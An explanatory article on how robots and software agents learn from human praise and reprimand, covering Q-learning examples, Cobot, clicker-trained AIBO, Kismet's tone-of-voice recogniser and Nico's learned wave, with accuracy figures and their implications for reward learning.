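# Vocal praise, reprimand and other affective feedback as reward signals for learning machines

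## What does it mean to reward a machine with praise?

In learning from human reward, a person trains a robot or software agent by watching it act and signaling approval or disapproval. The machine adjusts what it does next time. The signal can be a button press, a typed or spoken word, a tone of voice, a smile or a pat on the head. Researchers call the method interactive reinforcement learning, or shaping, a term from animal training. The person is the trainer (many papers say "teacher") and the machine is the learner.

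The method is appealing partly because it requires little skill from the trainer. *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents* (Knox, Fasel and Stone, 2009) compares it with two alternatives, demonstration and advice. A person must be able to operate the robot to demonstrate a task, and the robot must understand language to take advice in ordinary words. To criticise, a person only has to recognise good and bad behaviour. The other attraction is faster learning. A machine that starts from nothing may need hundreds or hundreds of thousands of attempts at a task, and a robotic car cannot attempt a mountain road a thousand times. Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) gave similar problems with reinforcement learning on robots, including long training times, rare rewards and the danger of free exploration, as reasons for involving a human.

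### Two doors

A small example can illustrate the basic terms of reinforcement learning. A robot with a low battery stands in a corridor with two doors. The right door leads to a weak charger worth 2 points. The left door leads to an empty anteroom worth nothing, but a strong charger worth 10 points is one move further on. The robot's situation at a given moment (in the corridor, in the anteroom) is its *state*. Going left, going right and driving on are its *actions*. The points are the *reward*, and they are called *environmental reward* because a program computes them from the task itself. The robot's rule for choosing an action in each state is its *policy*.

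The better door depends on how much a later reward counts. The *discount factor*, a number from 0 to 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. At 0.9, the left door is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, more than the right door's 2. At 0.1, it is worth only 1, so the robot should choose the weak charger. Each of these totals is a *Q-value*, the discounted reward that the robot can expect if it takes a particular action now and follows a given policy afterwards.

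The *advantage* of an action is its Q-value minus the policy's average Q-value in the same state. With a discount factor of 0.9, the left door has a Q-value of 9 and the right door has a Q-value of 2. A robot that picks a door by tossing a coin averages 5.5, so going left has an advantage of 3.5 and going right has an advantage of −3.5. If the robot later goes left every time, its average rises to 9 and the advantage of going left falls to zero, even though the reward behind the door is the same.

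At the start the robot knows none of these values and has to estimate them from experience. Q-learning, a standard method, corrects one estimate after each action:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (reward + discount factor × best estimate in the next state − old estimate)

Let every estimate begin at 0, with a learning rate of 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.9. On its first trip through the left door the robot finds the strong charger, and its estimate for driving on from the anteroom rises from 0 to 5, halfway to the 10 points it received. The estimate for the door itself stays at 0, since the robot had no inkling of the charger when it went through. On the second trip the door gets its share:

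0 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0) = 2.25

That is already more than the weak charger can provide. The estimate rises to 4.5 after a third trip and approaches 9 with further trips. The reward received at the charger thus raises the estimated value of the earlier choice that led there.

### A person in place of the points

We can replace the points with a trainer in the corridor who says "good" or "no". A program turns "good" into +1 and "no" into −1. These numbers are called *human reward*, and the formula can use them just as it used the points, but they behave differently.

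Praise and reprimand come late, because the trainer needs a moment to see what the robot did and to speak. By then the robot may be halfway across the anteroom. A learner that attaches each reward to its most recent action will credit driving across the room instead of what the robot did at the door. Deciding which earlier action a piece of feedback refers to is the problem of *credit assignment*.

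A charger provides a reward on every visit, but a trainer often gives no praise because she is distracted or sees no point in repeating herself. If the program scores silence as 0, silence lowers its estimate of a good choice. For example, an estimate of 1 for the left door drops to 0.5 after a single trip without praise, if no praise follows in the anteroom either.

Praise and reprimand also depend on what the trainer knows, notices and expects. A trainer who has never heard of the strong charger will praise the robot for choosing the right-hand door, and the robot will learn to use it. A trainer who knows about the charger will say "good" as soon as the robot turns left, before it has charged at all, because she is predicting the result. Knox and colleagues made the same point with checkers, where a trainer may criticise a move that loses no pieces because she can see the trouble it will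 cause later. They suggested that human reward is closer to a judgement of an action's long-term value than to a score for its immediate result, though they had not tested this conjecture. They also had the impression that trainers accept a range of behaviours, and that the range widens when a trainer grows bored and narrows when the learner does better than expected.

Praise and criticism are also not necessarily equal and opposite signals. In *Socially Guided Machine Learning*, a doctoral thesis built around the computer game Sophie's Kitchen, Thomaz (2006) found that people used positive and negative feedback asymmetrically. Coding praise as +1 and criticism as −1 misses this difference.

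### The channel and the number

Feedback usually reaches the learning algorithm as a single number, whatever the trainer did to produce it. Knox and colleagues required only that a program be able to convert the approval into such a number, and named push-buttons and speech-to-text software as two ways to do it. Some channels need much more work than others before the conversion.

| Channel | What the machine has to detect | Where researchers used it |
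|---|---|---|
| Button, key or mouse | A press or a movement of the hand | Sophie's Kitchen; most studies of TAMER, a method that predicts the trainer's feedback |
| Typed word | A command in a line of text | Cobot, an agent in an online text world |
| Spoken word | Which word the trainer said | Clicker training of the robot dog AIBO |
| Tone of voice (prosody) | Pitch, loudness, timing and rhythm | Kismet, a robot head that sorted praise from reprimand |
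| Facial expression | A positive or negative expression | Broekens's experiments of 2007 |
| Touch | Pressure on a sensor | Clicker training of AIBO |
| Presence | How many people are nearby | Minerva, a museum tour guide |

The difference between a word and a tone matters when reading this literature. A robot that reacts to the word "good" has recognised the word, and would react the same way if the trainer said it with contempt. Many experiments that people describe as learning from praise involved no voice.

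A program that detects a signal must also interpret it. Broekens (2011), in *Robot Learning from Feedback*, separated the form of a signal from its intention. A smile after the robot has turned towards the food is feedback on what it did. A gesture towards the correct turn, before the robot has chosen, is *guidance*. People mix the two, and a program that treats every friendly signal as reward for the last action will sometimes reinforce the wrong thing. Designers can also use a correctly interpreted signal in more than one way. They can add it to the environmental reward, and the learner will then spread it back over earlier actions, as in the corridor. Or they can treat it as a direct estimate of value, so that it already represents the rewards to come. Broekens thought it unclear at the time which worked best.

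In much of the robotics literature, including work by Knox and colleagues, "negative reinforcement" means criticism. In psychology, however, reinforcement always makes a behaviour more frequent. The animal trainer Karen Pryor explained in *Don't Shoot the Dog* that a negative reinforcer is something unpleasant, such as a yank on a leash, and that the behaviour that averts it becomes more common. An alarm that stops when a robot turns left would be negative reinforcement for turning left. Saying "no" after the robot turns right, to make right turns rarer, is what psychologists call punishment.

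### A virtual dog and a robot dog

Several of the first machines to learn this way were modeled on dogs. In *Integrated learning for interactive synthetic characters*, Blumberg and colleagues (2002) described a method for animated characters to learn in real time, based on reinforcement learning and supplemented with ideas from animal training. Their virtual dog learned sequences of several actions and linked them to spoken commands, but approval came through clicker training rather than speech.

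In clicker training, the trainer first clicks a small noisemaker and gives the animal a treat, some 20 to 50 times, until the animal gets excited at the sound alone. The treat is the primary reinforcer, which the animal already wants, and the click becomes a secondary reinforcer, which signals that a treat is coming. The trainer then clicks at each step towards the behaviour she wants. To teach a dog to spin clockwise, she first clicks when it turns its head slightly to the right, later clicks only when it turns its body as well, and gives the treat when it completes the spin. She adds the command word only after that, then tests and refines the result.

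Kaplan, Oudeyer and colleagues (2002), in *Robotic clicker training*, applied this procedure to an enhanced version of AIBO, Sony's four-legged robot. They did so because waiting for a robot to produce a behaviour by chance took too long when it had a large repertoire. In an earlier prototype, described in Kaplan and Oudeyer's patent *Training of autonomous robots*, the trainer waited until the robot happened to sit down and then said "sit". AIBO could perform dances and gymnastic moves that an owner would almost never see by chance.

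In their version the "click" was the spoken word "good". The primary reinforcer was a pat on the head, which a pressure sensor registered, or the word "Bravo". The trainer could teach the link by giving the two signals in succession, preferably more than 30 times, or could skip this and press the robot's front left foot twice to mark the next signal as the secondary reinforcer. After that, "good" made the robot try behaviours close to the one it had just performed. "Bravo" made it store the behaviour, or the whole sequence, along with any command the trainer gave next.

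The robot needs a way to measure how close one behaviour is to another. The inventors considered two. The first describes each behaviour by features such as the starting posture, the body part involved and the apparent goal, and treats behaviours with similar features as neighbours. The second is a graph in which each behaviour leads to certain others with set probabilities. Someone who wants the robot to dig might therefore say "good" when it sits, "good" again when it moves a front leg, and "Bravo" when it scratches at the floor.

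In this design, "good" works rather like "warmer" in a children's game of hunt-the-object, and only "Bravo" approves the result. Praise is never added up as points. The design suits a toy with a fixed stock of movements. Kaplan and colleagues called the method promising, but how well it works is harder to judge. Knox and colleagues pointed out that neither Kaplan's team nor Blumberg's evaluated their dogs with an explicit measure of performance, and that it remained unclear whether either method would carry over to more complicated tasks.

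### Cobot

Much better records exist for Cobot, a software agent in LambdaMOO. In this text-only online world, people move between rooms, talk, and act on one another by typing verbs such as "comfort" or "hug". Cobot spent most of its time in the Living Room, usually with five to twenty users, who already knew it well. Isbell, Kearns and colleagues (2006) reported in *Cobot in LambdaMOO* that when Cobot began to answer questions about who socialised with whom, the share of events in the room directed at it rose from 3 in 1,000 to more than 50 in 1,000.

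In *Cobot* (2001), Isbell, Shelton and colleagues then let the program act unprompted and learn from users' responses. Every few minutes it picked one of nine actions. It could stay silent, raise a topic in one of four ways, start a "roll call" (a local word game) in one of two ways, comment on the mood of the room, or introduce two users to each other. Anyone could type "reward" or "punish", and the program also counted customary verbs such as "hug" and "spank", but gave them less weight. Any feedback that arrived before the next action counted towards the current one. Some of it was misdirected, because users also rewarded or punished Cobot for its older habit of replying when they addressed it, and the program had no way to separate this feedback from responses to its unprompted actions.

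Because users wanted different things, Cobot kept a separate set of estimates for each user and blended the policies of whoever was in the room. This also prevented the most active trainers from imposing their preferences on everyone else.

Between 10 May and 10 October 2000, Cobot took 63,123 such actions and received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users, or about one for every twenty actions. These users belonged to a community that was fond of the agent and curious about machines. The feedback was also unevenly spread among them. Of the 254 users, 218 gave feedback 20 times or fewer, 15 gave it 50 times or more, and one, "User M", gave it 594 times, nearly a fifth of the total.

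Cobot learned almost nothing for most users, and its policy for them stayed close to choosing each of the nine actions equally often. It learned much more for the few users who kept training it. User M liked roll calls, and the policy for User M chose them with a probability of 0.99. User S preferred remarks about the room, and the policy for User S chose them with a probability of 0.38, compared with 0.11 if all actions were equally likely. Cobot's behaviour shifted towards roll calls when User M came in and shifted back when User M left. *Training a Robot via Human Feedback*, a later study with a physical robot, cites Cobot as the precedent for using human reward to tailor behaviour to individual users.

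The average reward that Cobot collected fell over the five months. In an ordinary reinforcement learning experiment this would mean failure, but Isbell and colleagues gave two other explanations. The first is that LambdaMOO's users prize novelty, so a joke they enjoyed at first could irritate them months later, though the researchers admitted that they could not easily measure this. The second, which has firmer support, is that once Cobot behaved as users wished, they apparently saw no need to keep praising it or to punish the occasional slip. Users M and S both gave feedback less often as time went on, even though Cobot had by then learned to do what they liked.

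## Can a machine tell praise from reprimand by tone of voice?

Cobot's users typed their feedback, so the program never had to judge tone of voice. A robot that learns from spoken praise has to recognise the praise first. Engineers working on this around 2000 took many of their ideas from research on baby talk. Infants respond to the emotion in a voice before they know many words, and a robot without language likewise has to rely on tone.

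### How parents praise and scold

Adults who talk to babies raise their pitch, exaggerate its rises and falls and keep their phrases short, a style researchers call infant-directed speech, or motherese. The psychologist Anne Fernald found that its melody also depends on what the parent wants. Breazeal (2002), in *Regulation and Entrainment in Human–Robot Interaction*, gives examples of the four patterns Fernald described. Praise such as "That's a good bo-o-y!" rises and then falls steeply in pitch, and stays loud at the peak. A prohibition such as "No no, baby" is low, loud and clipped. Comfort ("Oh, honey") is low, soft and drawn out, with a falling pitch. A call for attention ("Can you get it?") is louder, with a rising pitch. Fernald suggested that these sounds act directly on the infant's emotions, so that the child relaxes or becomes alert, and approaches an unfamiliar object or avoids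 it.

Some of the patterns are similar. *Relating Intonational Pragmatics to the Pitch Realizations of Highly Frequent Words* (Quam, Yuan and Swingley, 2008) summarises a 1989 experiment in which Fernald had mothers produce all four kinds of utterance. Comfort and prohibition both had low, falling pitch, although prohibitions were louder and shorter and fell more sharply. Approval and calls for attention both had a high average pitch and a wide pitch range, and differed mainly in loudness. A machine that relies only on high, varied pitch will therefore confuse approval with calls for attention.

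Parents in many countries change their speech to infants in similar ways. In *A cross-language study of prosodic modifications in mothers' and fathers' speech* (2009, first printed in 1989), Fernald, Taeschner and colleagues compared parents who spoke French, Italian, German, Japanese, British English or American English. In all six groups, they found that parents used higher and more variable pitch, shorter utterances and longer pauses when speaking to their infants. They also found differences between languages and warned against assuming that results from American English hold elsewhere.

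That study concerned baby talk as a whole. Better evidence on the separate intentions comes from listeners who cannot understand the words. Bryant and Barrett recorded English-speaking mothers and played the recordings to Shuar villagers in Ecuador. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Baby Talk Is Universal*, the villagers told baby talk from adult talk with 73% accuracy and reliably recognised approval, prohibition, comfort and attention. *Motherese in Interaction*, a systematic review, describes similar findings with adults who heard a language they did not speak, or speech filtered to remove its content.

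For *Approval and disapproval* (1993), Fernald played approvals and prohibitions to 120 five-month-olds in English, nonsense English, German, Italian and Japanese. The infants smiled more at approvals and looked unhappy more often at prohibitions. These differences were small, and they disappeared when the speech was in Japanese or in English spoken as adults speak to each other. The infants did not consistently look longer towards either kind of speech.

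Research on vocal emotion in general also finds that some patterns are shared across cultures and others are local. Bryant's review *Vocal communication across cultures* discusses an analysis of 37 studies, in which listeners recognised emotions best in voices from their own culture and did worse as the cultural distance grew. The review also describes a dispute over experiments with the Himba of Namibia. One team reported that Himba listeners could match wordless British vocalisations to stories about fear, anger and other emotions. A second team failed to replicate this, and found that listeners succeeded only when one of the two sounds was pleasant and the other unpleasant. Bryant objects that the second team did not check whether its listeners had understood the stories. The dispute matters less for a robot that only has to tell praise from reprimand, because the two differ mostly in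 whether they are pleasant or unpleasant.

A harder problem is that parents often speak without the expected melody. Quam and colleagues analysed about 100 hours of recordings of 16 mothers with infants aged 9 to 15 months, and measured some 3,300 instances of eight common words at the ends of statements. About half were flat in pitch. "Good" rose and fell more often than "no" did, as Fernald's work would predict, but it was still flat more often than it rose and fell. "No" was consistently low. The study excluded utterances transcribed with a final exclamation mark, which probably removed some of the most enthusiastic praise. Even so, a program that relies on the rise and fall will miss much everyday approval, whereas low pitch is a fairly consistent sign of "no".

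### Baby Ears

In 1998 Malcolm Slaney and Gerald McRoberts published "Baby Ears", a system that sorted recordings of adults talking to infants into approval, prohibition and calls for attention. It had fewer than 100 examples from each speaker. Oudeyer (2003), in *The production and recognition of emotions in speech*, puts its accuracy at around 80% when the program had learned from the same person's voice. Random guessing among the three classes would give 33%.

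Oudeyer also cites Baby Ears on the great variation between speakers. One person's excited voice may have the same pitch as another's ordinary voice, so a program that has learned from one parent cannot simply apply the same thresholds to another. Kismet's builders, who used the Baby Ears recordings for early versions of their own recogniser, faced the same problem.

### How the Kismet recogniser worked

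Kismet, a robot built at MIT, had movable eyes, eyelids, eyebrows, ears and lips. Its designers made it look like a young creature, partly because they expected people to speak to it as one and exaggerate their tone. *Recognition of Affective Communicative Intent in Robot-Directed Speech* (Breazeal and Aryananda, 2002) describes a recogniser that relied on this exaggeration to sort each utterance into one of Fernald's four classes or a fifth class, neutral speech. Without the neutral class, the recogniser could have classified any friendly remark as praise.

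The training data came from two women who often worked with Kismet as its "caregivers". They spoke to the robot through a wireless microphone in its usual surroundings and deliberately expressed each of the five intentions. The researchers removed recordings with very loud noises, which left 726 utterances.

Software then measured the pitch and energy (roughly, loudness) of each utterance from moment to moment. Where a slice of sound probably contained no voice, the program set its pitch to zero and left it out of the pitch calculations. It also discarded a few isolated, very high pitch readings if the rest of the utterance was far lower, since a speaker's pitch normally changes smoothly. It calculated twelve features from the remaining measurements, including the mean and variance of the pitch and the range and variance of the energy. The software could also identify speech sounds, but the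 recogniser ignored them, so it could not distinguish "good robot" from "bad robot" spoken in the same tone.

To turn features into classes, Breazeal and Aryananda used Gaussian mixture models. Suppose that we plot every approval as a point on a chart, with average pitch along one side and energy variance along the other. The points will form one or more clusters. A Gaussian mixture model describes each cluster as a smooth hill, highest where the points are densest:

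p(x) = π₁f(x; φ₁) + π₂f(x; φ₂) + … + πₖf(x; φₖ)

Here x stands for the features of one utterance, and p(x) measures how typical those features are of the class. Each f is a hill, φ gives its position and shape, and π gives its share of the total, with all shares adding up to 1. The program fitted such a model to each class and assigned a new utterance to the class whose model made its features most likely. Expectation maximisation, a standard procedure, repeatedly adjusted the hills to fit the data, and the program added another hill whenever the existing ones failed a test of how closely the data followed a bell curve.

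The researchers first built a single classifier for all five classes. They trained it on part of the recordings and tested it on the rest, repeating this 100 times with different splits. The best version used five features and was right 78.8% of the time on average. It misclassified 29% of approvals but less than 9% of prohibitions. Adding a sixth feature reduced the average to 61.5%, perhaps because there were too few recordings to fit the more complicated model.

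A chart of average pitch against energy variance showed where the trouble lay. Prohibitions had a low pitch and a highly variable energy, and comforting utterances had a low pitch and a steady energy. Approvals and calls for attention occupied the same region, high on both measures, and neutral speech overlapped with comfort. Breazeal and Aryananda therefore replaced the single classifier with a series of smaller decisions:

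1. The program uses energy alone to separate quiet speech, which is either comforting or neutral, from everything else. This step was 93.6% correct in tests on held-out recordings.
2. If the utterance is quiet, the program looks for the smooth fall in pitch that marks comfort, along with the length and number of the pitch segments and the range of the energy (80.3% correct). If the utterance is loud, the program uses the average and variance of the pitch and the variance of the energy to choose between prohibition, louder neutral speech, and a combined class of approval and attention (92.1%).
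3. If the utterance falls into the combined class, the program has to decide between approval and attention (70.5%, where a coin toss would give 50%).

The third decision uses Fernald's rise and fall. The program fits a cubic polynomial to each unbroken stretch of pitch and checks for a steep upward slope followed by a steep downward one. It records the length of the longest stretch with this shape, or zero if there is none, and combines that length with the variance of the pitch. Breazeal and Aryananda thought that high accuracy on this last step would be very difficult without attention to the words.

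### Results with familiar and unfamiliar voices

The final test used 371 new utterances from the same two women. The program classified 304 of them (81.9%) correctly. Each row below shows how the program classified one kind of utterance.

| Speaker's intention | Classed as approval | Attention | Prohibition | Comfort | Neutral | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval (84) | 64 | 15 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 76.2% |
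| Attention (77) | 21 | 55 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 71.4% |
| Prohibition (80) | 0 | 1 | 78 | 0 | 1 | 97.5% |
| Comfort (68) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 55 | 13 | 80.9% |
| Neutral (62) | 3 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 52 | 83.9% |

(The paper prints 74.3% for attention, but 55 out of 77 is 71.4%.)

The columns matter as much as the rows, because a robot has only the program's classification to act on. All 78 utterances that the program classed as prohibitions were prohibitions. Of the 88 that it classed as approvals, 64 were approvals, 21 were calls for attention and 3 were neutral. With these two speakers, then, Kismet's detection of a prohibition was almost completely reliable, but about one in four utterances classed as approvals was something else.

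Breazeal and Aryananda next invited five women who had not worked with the robot and whose voices the program had not been trained on. Between them the women spoke English, Russian, French, German and Indonesian. They were asked to praise, scold and comfort Kismet, and to get its attention. An independent observer labelled the 266 resulting utterances and rated how strongly each expressed its message.

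| Intention | Strong | Medium | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | 14 of 18 (78%) | 8 of 20 (40%) | 1 of 14 (7%) |
| Prohibition | 20 of 23 (87%) | 12 of 36 (33%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| Attention | 8 of 20 (40%) | 14 of 24 (58%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |
| Comfort | 16 of 26 (62%) | 8 of 16 (50%) | 0 of 4 (0%) |

The paper reports 72.2% for strong approvals, but its count of 14 out of 18 works out to 77.8%. The program also recognised 24 of 29 neutral utterances.

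The classifier correctly identified 138 of the newcomers' 266 utterances, or 52%, compared with 82% for the caregivers. It missed more than half of the approvals and more than half of the prohibitions, usually because the speaker had not put enough feeling into them. Breazeal and Aryananda concluded that it did very well with the newcomers' voices, apart from particular trouble with comfort and calls for attention. That is fair for strong praise and strong reprimands, of which it caught 34 out of 41, but the observer rated only about a third of all the utterances as strong.

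The test was also easier than ordinary use because the women expressed particular intentions on request, one at a time, and could repeat themselves until they thought Kismet had understood. A trainer watching a robot work may mutter "good" without any special melody, as the mothers in the recordings that Quam and colleagues studied often did.

### Which mistakes do the most harm?

The program never classified an approval as a prohibition, or a prohibition as an approval, in either test. Breazeal and Aryananda had aimed for this from the start because they thought some errors would harm training more than others.

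In the two-door example, a single trip without praise cut the robot's estimate for the left door from 1 to 0.5. The same happens if the program mistakes praise for neutral speech and passes on a reward of 0. If it mistakes the praise for a prohibition and passes on −1, the estimate falls to 0. If the program were changed to make no update after neutral speech, the robot would only miss a lesson when praise was mistaken for neutral speech, but mistaking praise for a prohibition would still teach it the opposite of what the trainer meant.

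Breazeal and Aryananda also considered it acceptable to confuse approval with a call for attention. That seems right for a robot that only has to look cheerful or alert, but the confusion is more worrying if approval is to be used as a reward. A trainer may call "Hey, Kismet!" because the robot is looking at the wrong toy, and a program that classes this as praise will reward the robot for looking there. Of the 50 utterances by the five newcomers that the program classed as approval, 27 were calls for attention. Many of these contained the robot's name, which people tended to say with a rising and falling pitch, as they often did "hey" and "hello".

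### Kismet's face as a check

After the recogniser classified an utterance, Kismet's control software gave it three values: arousal (how stimulating it was), valence (how good or bad) and stance (whether to approach or withdraw). Approval had a strongly positive valence, fairly high arousal and an approaching stance. Prohibition had a strongly negative valence, low arousal and a withdrawing stance. The software combined these values with others from the robot's surroundings and internal state. Processes representing joy, anger, disgust, fear, sorrow and surprise then competed to control the robot's expression and behaviour. After praise Kismet usually smiled, and after a scolding it lowered its head and frowned.

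This arrangement reduced the effect of some classification mistakes. An active emotion took time to fade, so after a run of praise, the speaker had to repeat a reprimand before Kismet would look sad, and a single utterance classed as prohibition was not enough. The software could also use Kismet's current state to separate utterances that sound alike. It treated a soothing tone as comfort if Kismet was in distress and as encouragement otherwise.

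Speakers could see from Kismet's face whether it had recognized their intent. In one session that Breazeal describes, a woman said "Who's the pretty robot" and Kismet looked sad. She said "Oh no", then tried "You're great" in a much higher, more excited voice, and Kismet lifted its head and smiled. According to the researchers' notes, another woman's first five attempts at praise failed, but Kismet began to smile when she raised her pitch. In a third exchange, Kismet smiled during a scolding, and the speaker giggled, said that more volume would help, and scolded it more loudly. All of the newcomers kept repeating and varying what they said until Kismet's expression looked right to them.

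The speakers were, in effect, learning to speak in a way the machine could recognise. This helps communication but complicates using voice as a reward. If the machine mistakes praise for a reprimand, a program that updates after every utterance has already recorded a punishment by the time the speaker notices the machine's frown and repeats her praise. It may then count the repetitions as several rewards for one action. Breazeal and Aryananda's slower emotional system avoids abrupt reversals, but it adjusts the machine's mood, which does not identify which action the speaker praised.

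Timing is another difficulty. The recogniser gave its result about half a second after the speaker stopped, and the emotional response took another one or two seconds. People did not seem to mind, and often filled the gap with another phrase or two. But Breazeal and Aryananda warned that longer delays would make credit assignment unreliable.

Kismet never reached the stage where this could be tested. It recognised praise and reacted to it, but the praise did not yet change what it learned to do. The researchers planned to use the signal for teaching later, and said that it remained to be seen how the system would have to change. Natural speech would bring background noise, clipped recordings and long utterances with several melodies in them. (Other robots did learn from a trainer's voice, as the next section describes.)

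The recogniser was also specific to female speakers, and worked best for women who used motherese readily. The researchers observed informally that men and children of about twelve also exaggerated their tone with Kismet, though men were often more reserved. Breazeal and Aryananda proposed training a separate model for men or making the existing one less dependent on the speaker's sex. They also wanted the robot to learn which words tend to accompany which tones, so that "Good robot!" would eventually count as praise even in a flat voice.

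### From actors to ordinary speakers

Oudeyer, one of the researchers behind AIBO's clicker training, soon obtained much higher scores under easier conditions. He recorded six Japanese professionals, both men and women, who had voice-acting experience and imagined they were speaking to a pet robot. They said everyday phrases such as "Hello" and "I see" with joy, sadness, anger or no particular emotion. He collected 4,800 examples, 200 per speaker for each emotion, and human judges checked whether the tone suited the emotion.

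Oudeyer calculated 200 features from each recording and compared a wide range of learning algorithms. The best methods, which combined many simple decision trees or sets of rules, reached 95.7% accuracy. Several methods that earlier researchers had favoured scored about 10 percentage points lower on the same recordings, so earlier systems may have performed poorly partly because of their algorithms. But the 95.7% figure applies to voices the program had been trained on, and to actors who may have repeated themselves more than people ordinarily do. Oudeyer thought that even 60% accuracy on four emotions was out of reach at the time for a system that had to handle several speakers.

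Human listeners also do badly when they have only tone to go on. In experiments that Oudeyer discusses, American and Japanese listeners judged the emotion in nonsense phrases, and the best score was 60%. In normal conversation, people also rely on the situation and the speaker's face, and they may interpret the same intonation as different emotions in different contexts. For example, a trainer's "well", said in the same tone, may be heard as approval after a success or as despair after a third collision.

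Figures from 2002 and 2003 don't show how accurate the speech-emotion models and audio language models of 2025 and 2026 are, but they do suggest what a convincing test would need. A model that scores well on acted speech may still misread a tired trainer at home, and an average across speakers can hide poor results for men or for speakers of a particular language. Audio language models are also harder to test because they can respond to both the words and the sound of recorded speech. If such a model recognises a warm "good robot" as praise, it may have used only the words. To find out whether it also uses tone, an experimenter would have to record "good robot" in an angry voice, or a neutral phrase such as "you turned left" in both a pleased and a disappointed voice.

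## What have robots learned from spoken praise and reprimand?

Kismet could recognise a scolding and look sorry, but it did not learn to behave differently next time. A few years later, a humanoid robot called Nico did learn from spoken feedback, though on a very small task. In *Learning to refine behavior using prosodic feedback* (Kim and Scassellati, 2007), a person taught Nico how to wave by speaking to it after each attempt. The program used only the prosody of the speech.

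### Nico's wave

Nico waved by moving its elbow joint back and forth. It could choose from nine waves, which differed only in amplitude (how far the joint moved) and frequency (how fast it went back and forth). The trainer wanted one of these waves.

Software turned the trainer's voice into a reward in two stages. The first was a voice detector, needed because a microphone near a robot also picks up motors, footsteps and fans, and the program would otherwise treat some of this noise as praise. For each stretch of sound, the detector compared how likely that sound would be if it were speech and if it were background noise, and kept the stretch if it was more likely as speech. This is called a maximum-likelihood method.

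The second stage used a k-nearest-neighbours classifier, with k = 3, to decide whether the utterance was approving or disapproving. The program measured 15 prosodic features of the utterance and treated them as the coordinates of a point in a 15-dimensional space. It then found the three closest points among labelled examples of the same trainer's earlier speech. The new utterance received the label shared by at least two of the three, so ties were impossible.

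Kismet's recogniser fitted smooth, bell-shaped distributions to its recordings, whereas a nearest-neighbour classifier keeps the recordings themselves as examples. This avoids assumptions about the shape of a cluster, but the examples must resemble the voice being classified. Kim and Scassellati trained both the detector and the classifier on the individual trainer's voice, so a second trainer would have to supply new recordings.

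Nico then used Q-learning to search for the wave its trainer liked best. In a simplified version, the program keeps one estimate for each of the nine waves, scores approval as +1 and disapproval as −1, and ignores later reward. With a learning rate of 0.5, one approval raises a wave's estimate from 0 to 0.5, and a second raises it to 0.75. One disapproval lowers an untried wave's estimate from 0 to −0.5. The robot usually chooses the wave with the highest estimate but occasionally tries the others.

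Repetition makes this tolerant of a mediocre classifier. Suppose that the classifier is right with probability p, and errs equally often on praise and reprimand. The average reward for a wave that the trainer always praises is then

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

At 80% accuracy, the average reward is 0.6 for a wave the trainer likes and −0.6 for one she dislikes. The errors shrink the difference between good and bad waves, so the robot needs more trials, but good waves still earn more on average. Errors can mislead the robot when they cluster on one behaviour. If a trainer always approves of the gentlest wave in a quiet, low voice, the classifier may label her approval as a reprimand every time, and more trials will only reinforce the mistake.

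Nico learned the wave its trainer wanted, showing that the whole system could work live, from microphone to changed movement. But Kim and Scassellati demonstrated it with only one speaker, and a person could try all nine waves in a few minutes and pick the best by hand.

### An AIBO that provoked its own lessons

Nico's classifier needed labelled examples of one trainer's approval and disapproval. Collecting them is tedious for someone who has just bought a robot, and posed examples may mislead the program. In an earlier study, Austermann and Yamada had found that people's feedback during a real interaction differed from what they recorded in advance. In *Learning to Understand Expressions of Approval and Disapproval through Game-Based Training Tasks* (2009), they therefore had AIBO collect its examples while it played simple games with its user.

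The labels came from the games. In one game, Pairs, AIBO picked two face-down cards and the game server reported whether they matched. The user's next remark was probably praise if they matched and probably a reprimand if they did not, so the program could label the recording without understanding the words. AIBO could also make a bad move on purpose to record how that user expressed disapproval.

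The accuracy of the labels depends on the user and the program agreeing about which moves are good. The researchers projected the games onto a screen and had AIBO indicate its choices with movements and sounds, because the robot was clumsy with real objects. If it had dropped a card without noticing, it might have labeled the user's complaint as praise. The user also has to judge each move immediately. In Connect Four, which AIBO played against a computer opponent, people often could not tell whether a move was good, so their feedback became sparse and tentative, with remarks such as "Is this good?"

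AIBO's program grouped similar signals, then learned what each group meant to the user, without a dictionary of praise. For speech and prosody it used hidden Markov models, which describe a sound as a series of stages, each with typical acoustic features and a probability of passing to the next. The program compared each utterance with every stored phrase and also transcribed it as a new sequence of Japanese speech sounds. If the new sequence fitted clearly better, the program stored it as a new phrase. Otherwise it refined the closest stored phrase. For prosody, it sorted utterances into between two and ten groups by their overall pitch and energy and built one model for each group. It classified touches on the head or back by duration. Touches under half a second were typically slaps, and longer ones were strokes.

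The second step used the Rescorla–Wagner model, a formula from research on how animals learn associations. After a good move, the program strengthened the link between approval and each signal it had just received:

change in link = learning rates × (maximum strength − combined strength of existing links)

Suppose the maximum is 1 and the two learning rates, one for the signal and one for the approval, multiply to 0.5. A user who strokes AIBO's head after each good move raises the link between stroking and approval to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875. If she then adds "well done" to the stroke for the first time, the phrase gains only 0.5 × (1 − 0.875) = 0.0625, because the stroke already predicts approval. The phrase would have gained 0.5 if she had used it alone from the start. Psychologists call this effect blocking, and it lets the program rely on whichever signals a user gives most consistently.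 If a signal stops accompanying approval, the maximum becomes 0 and the link weakens, which helps to undo mistakes.

Austermann and Yamada also linked signals to one another. If a user says an unfamiliar phrase in a tone that the program already associates with approval, the program begins to associate the phrase with approval too, even when it does not know whether the move was good. Breazeal and Aryananda had hoped to give Kismet a similar ability.

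Five women and five men took part at a research institute in Tokyo, all speaking Japanese to the robot. The researchers later trained and tested the program separately on each person's recordings, using different examples for training and testing.

| Signal | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between users |
|---|---|---|
| Speech (the phrase) | 83.53% | 8.30 points |
| Prosody | 84.27% | 8.57 points |
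| Touch | 88.17% | 11.77 points |
| All three combined | 95.97% | 3.30 points |

Prosody alone was about as informative as the phrase alone. By the formula above, a learner that used only prosody would receive an average reward of about 0.69 for an action that deserved 1, and one that used both signals would receive 0.92. The program also used the game as context during training. When several stored models fitted a sound, it favoured those it already associated with the feedback it expected. Without this context, accuracy fell to 77.42% for speech alone and 93.95% for speech and prosody combined.

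The program's remaining errors were harmful because it mistook about 4% of approvals for disapprovals and about 4% of disapprovals for approvals. Kismet's recogniser never confused the two in its tests, but it could class an unclear utterance as neutral. With only two classes, as in AIBO and Nico, every mistake reverses the reward.

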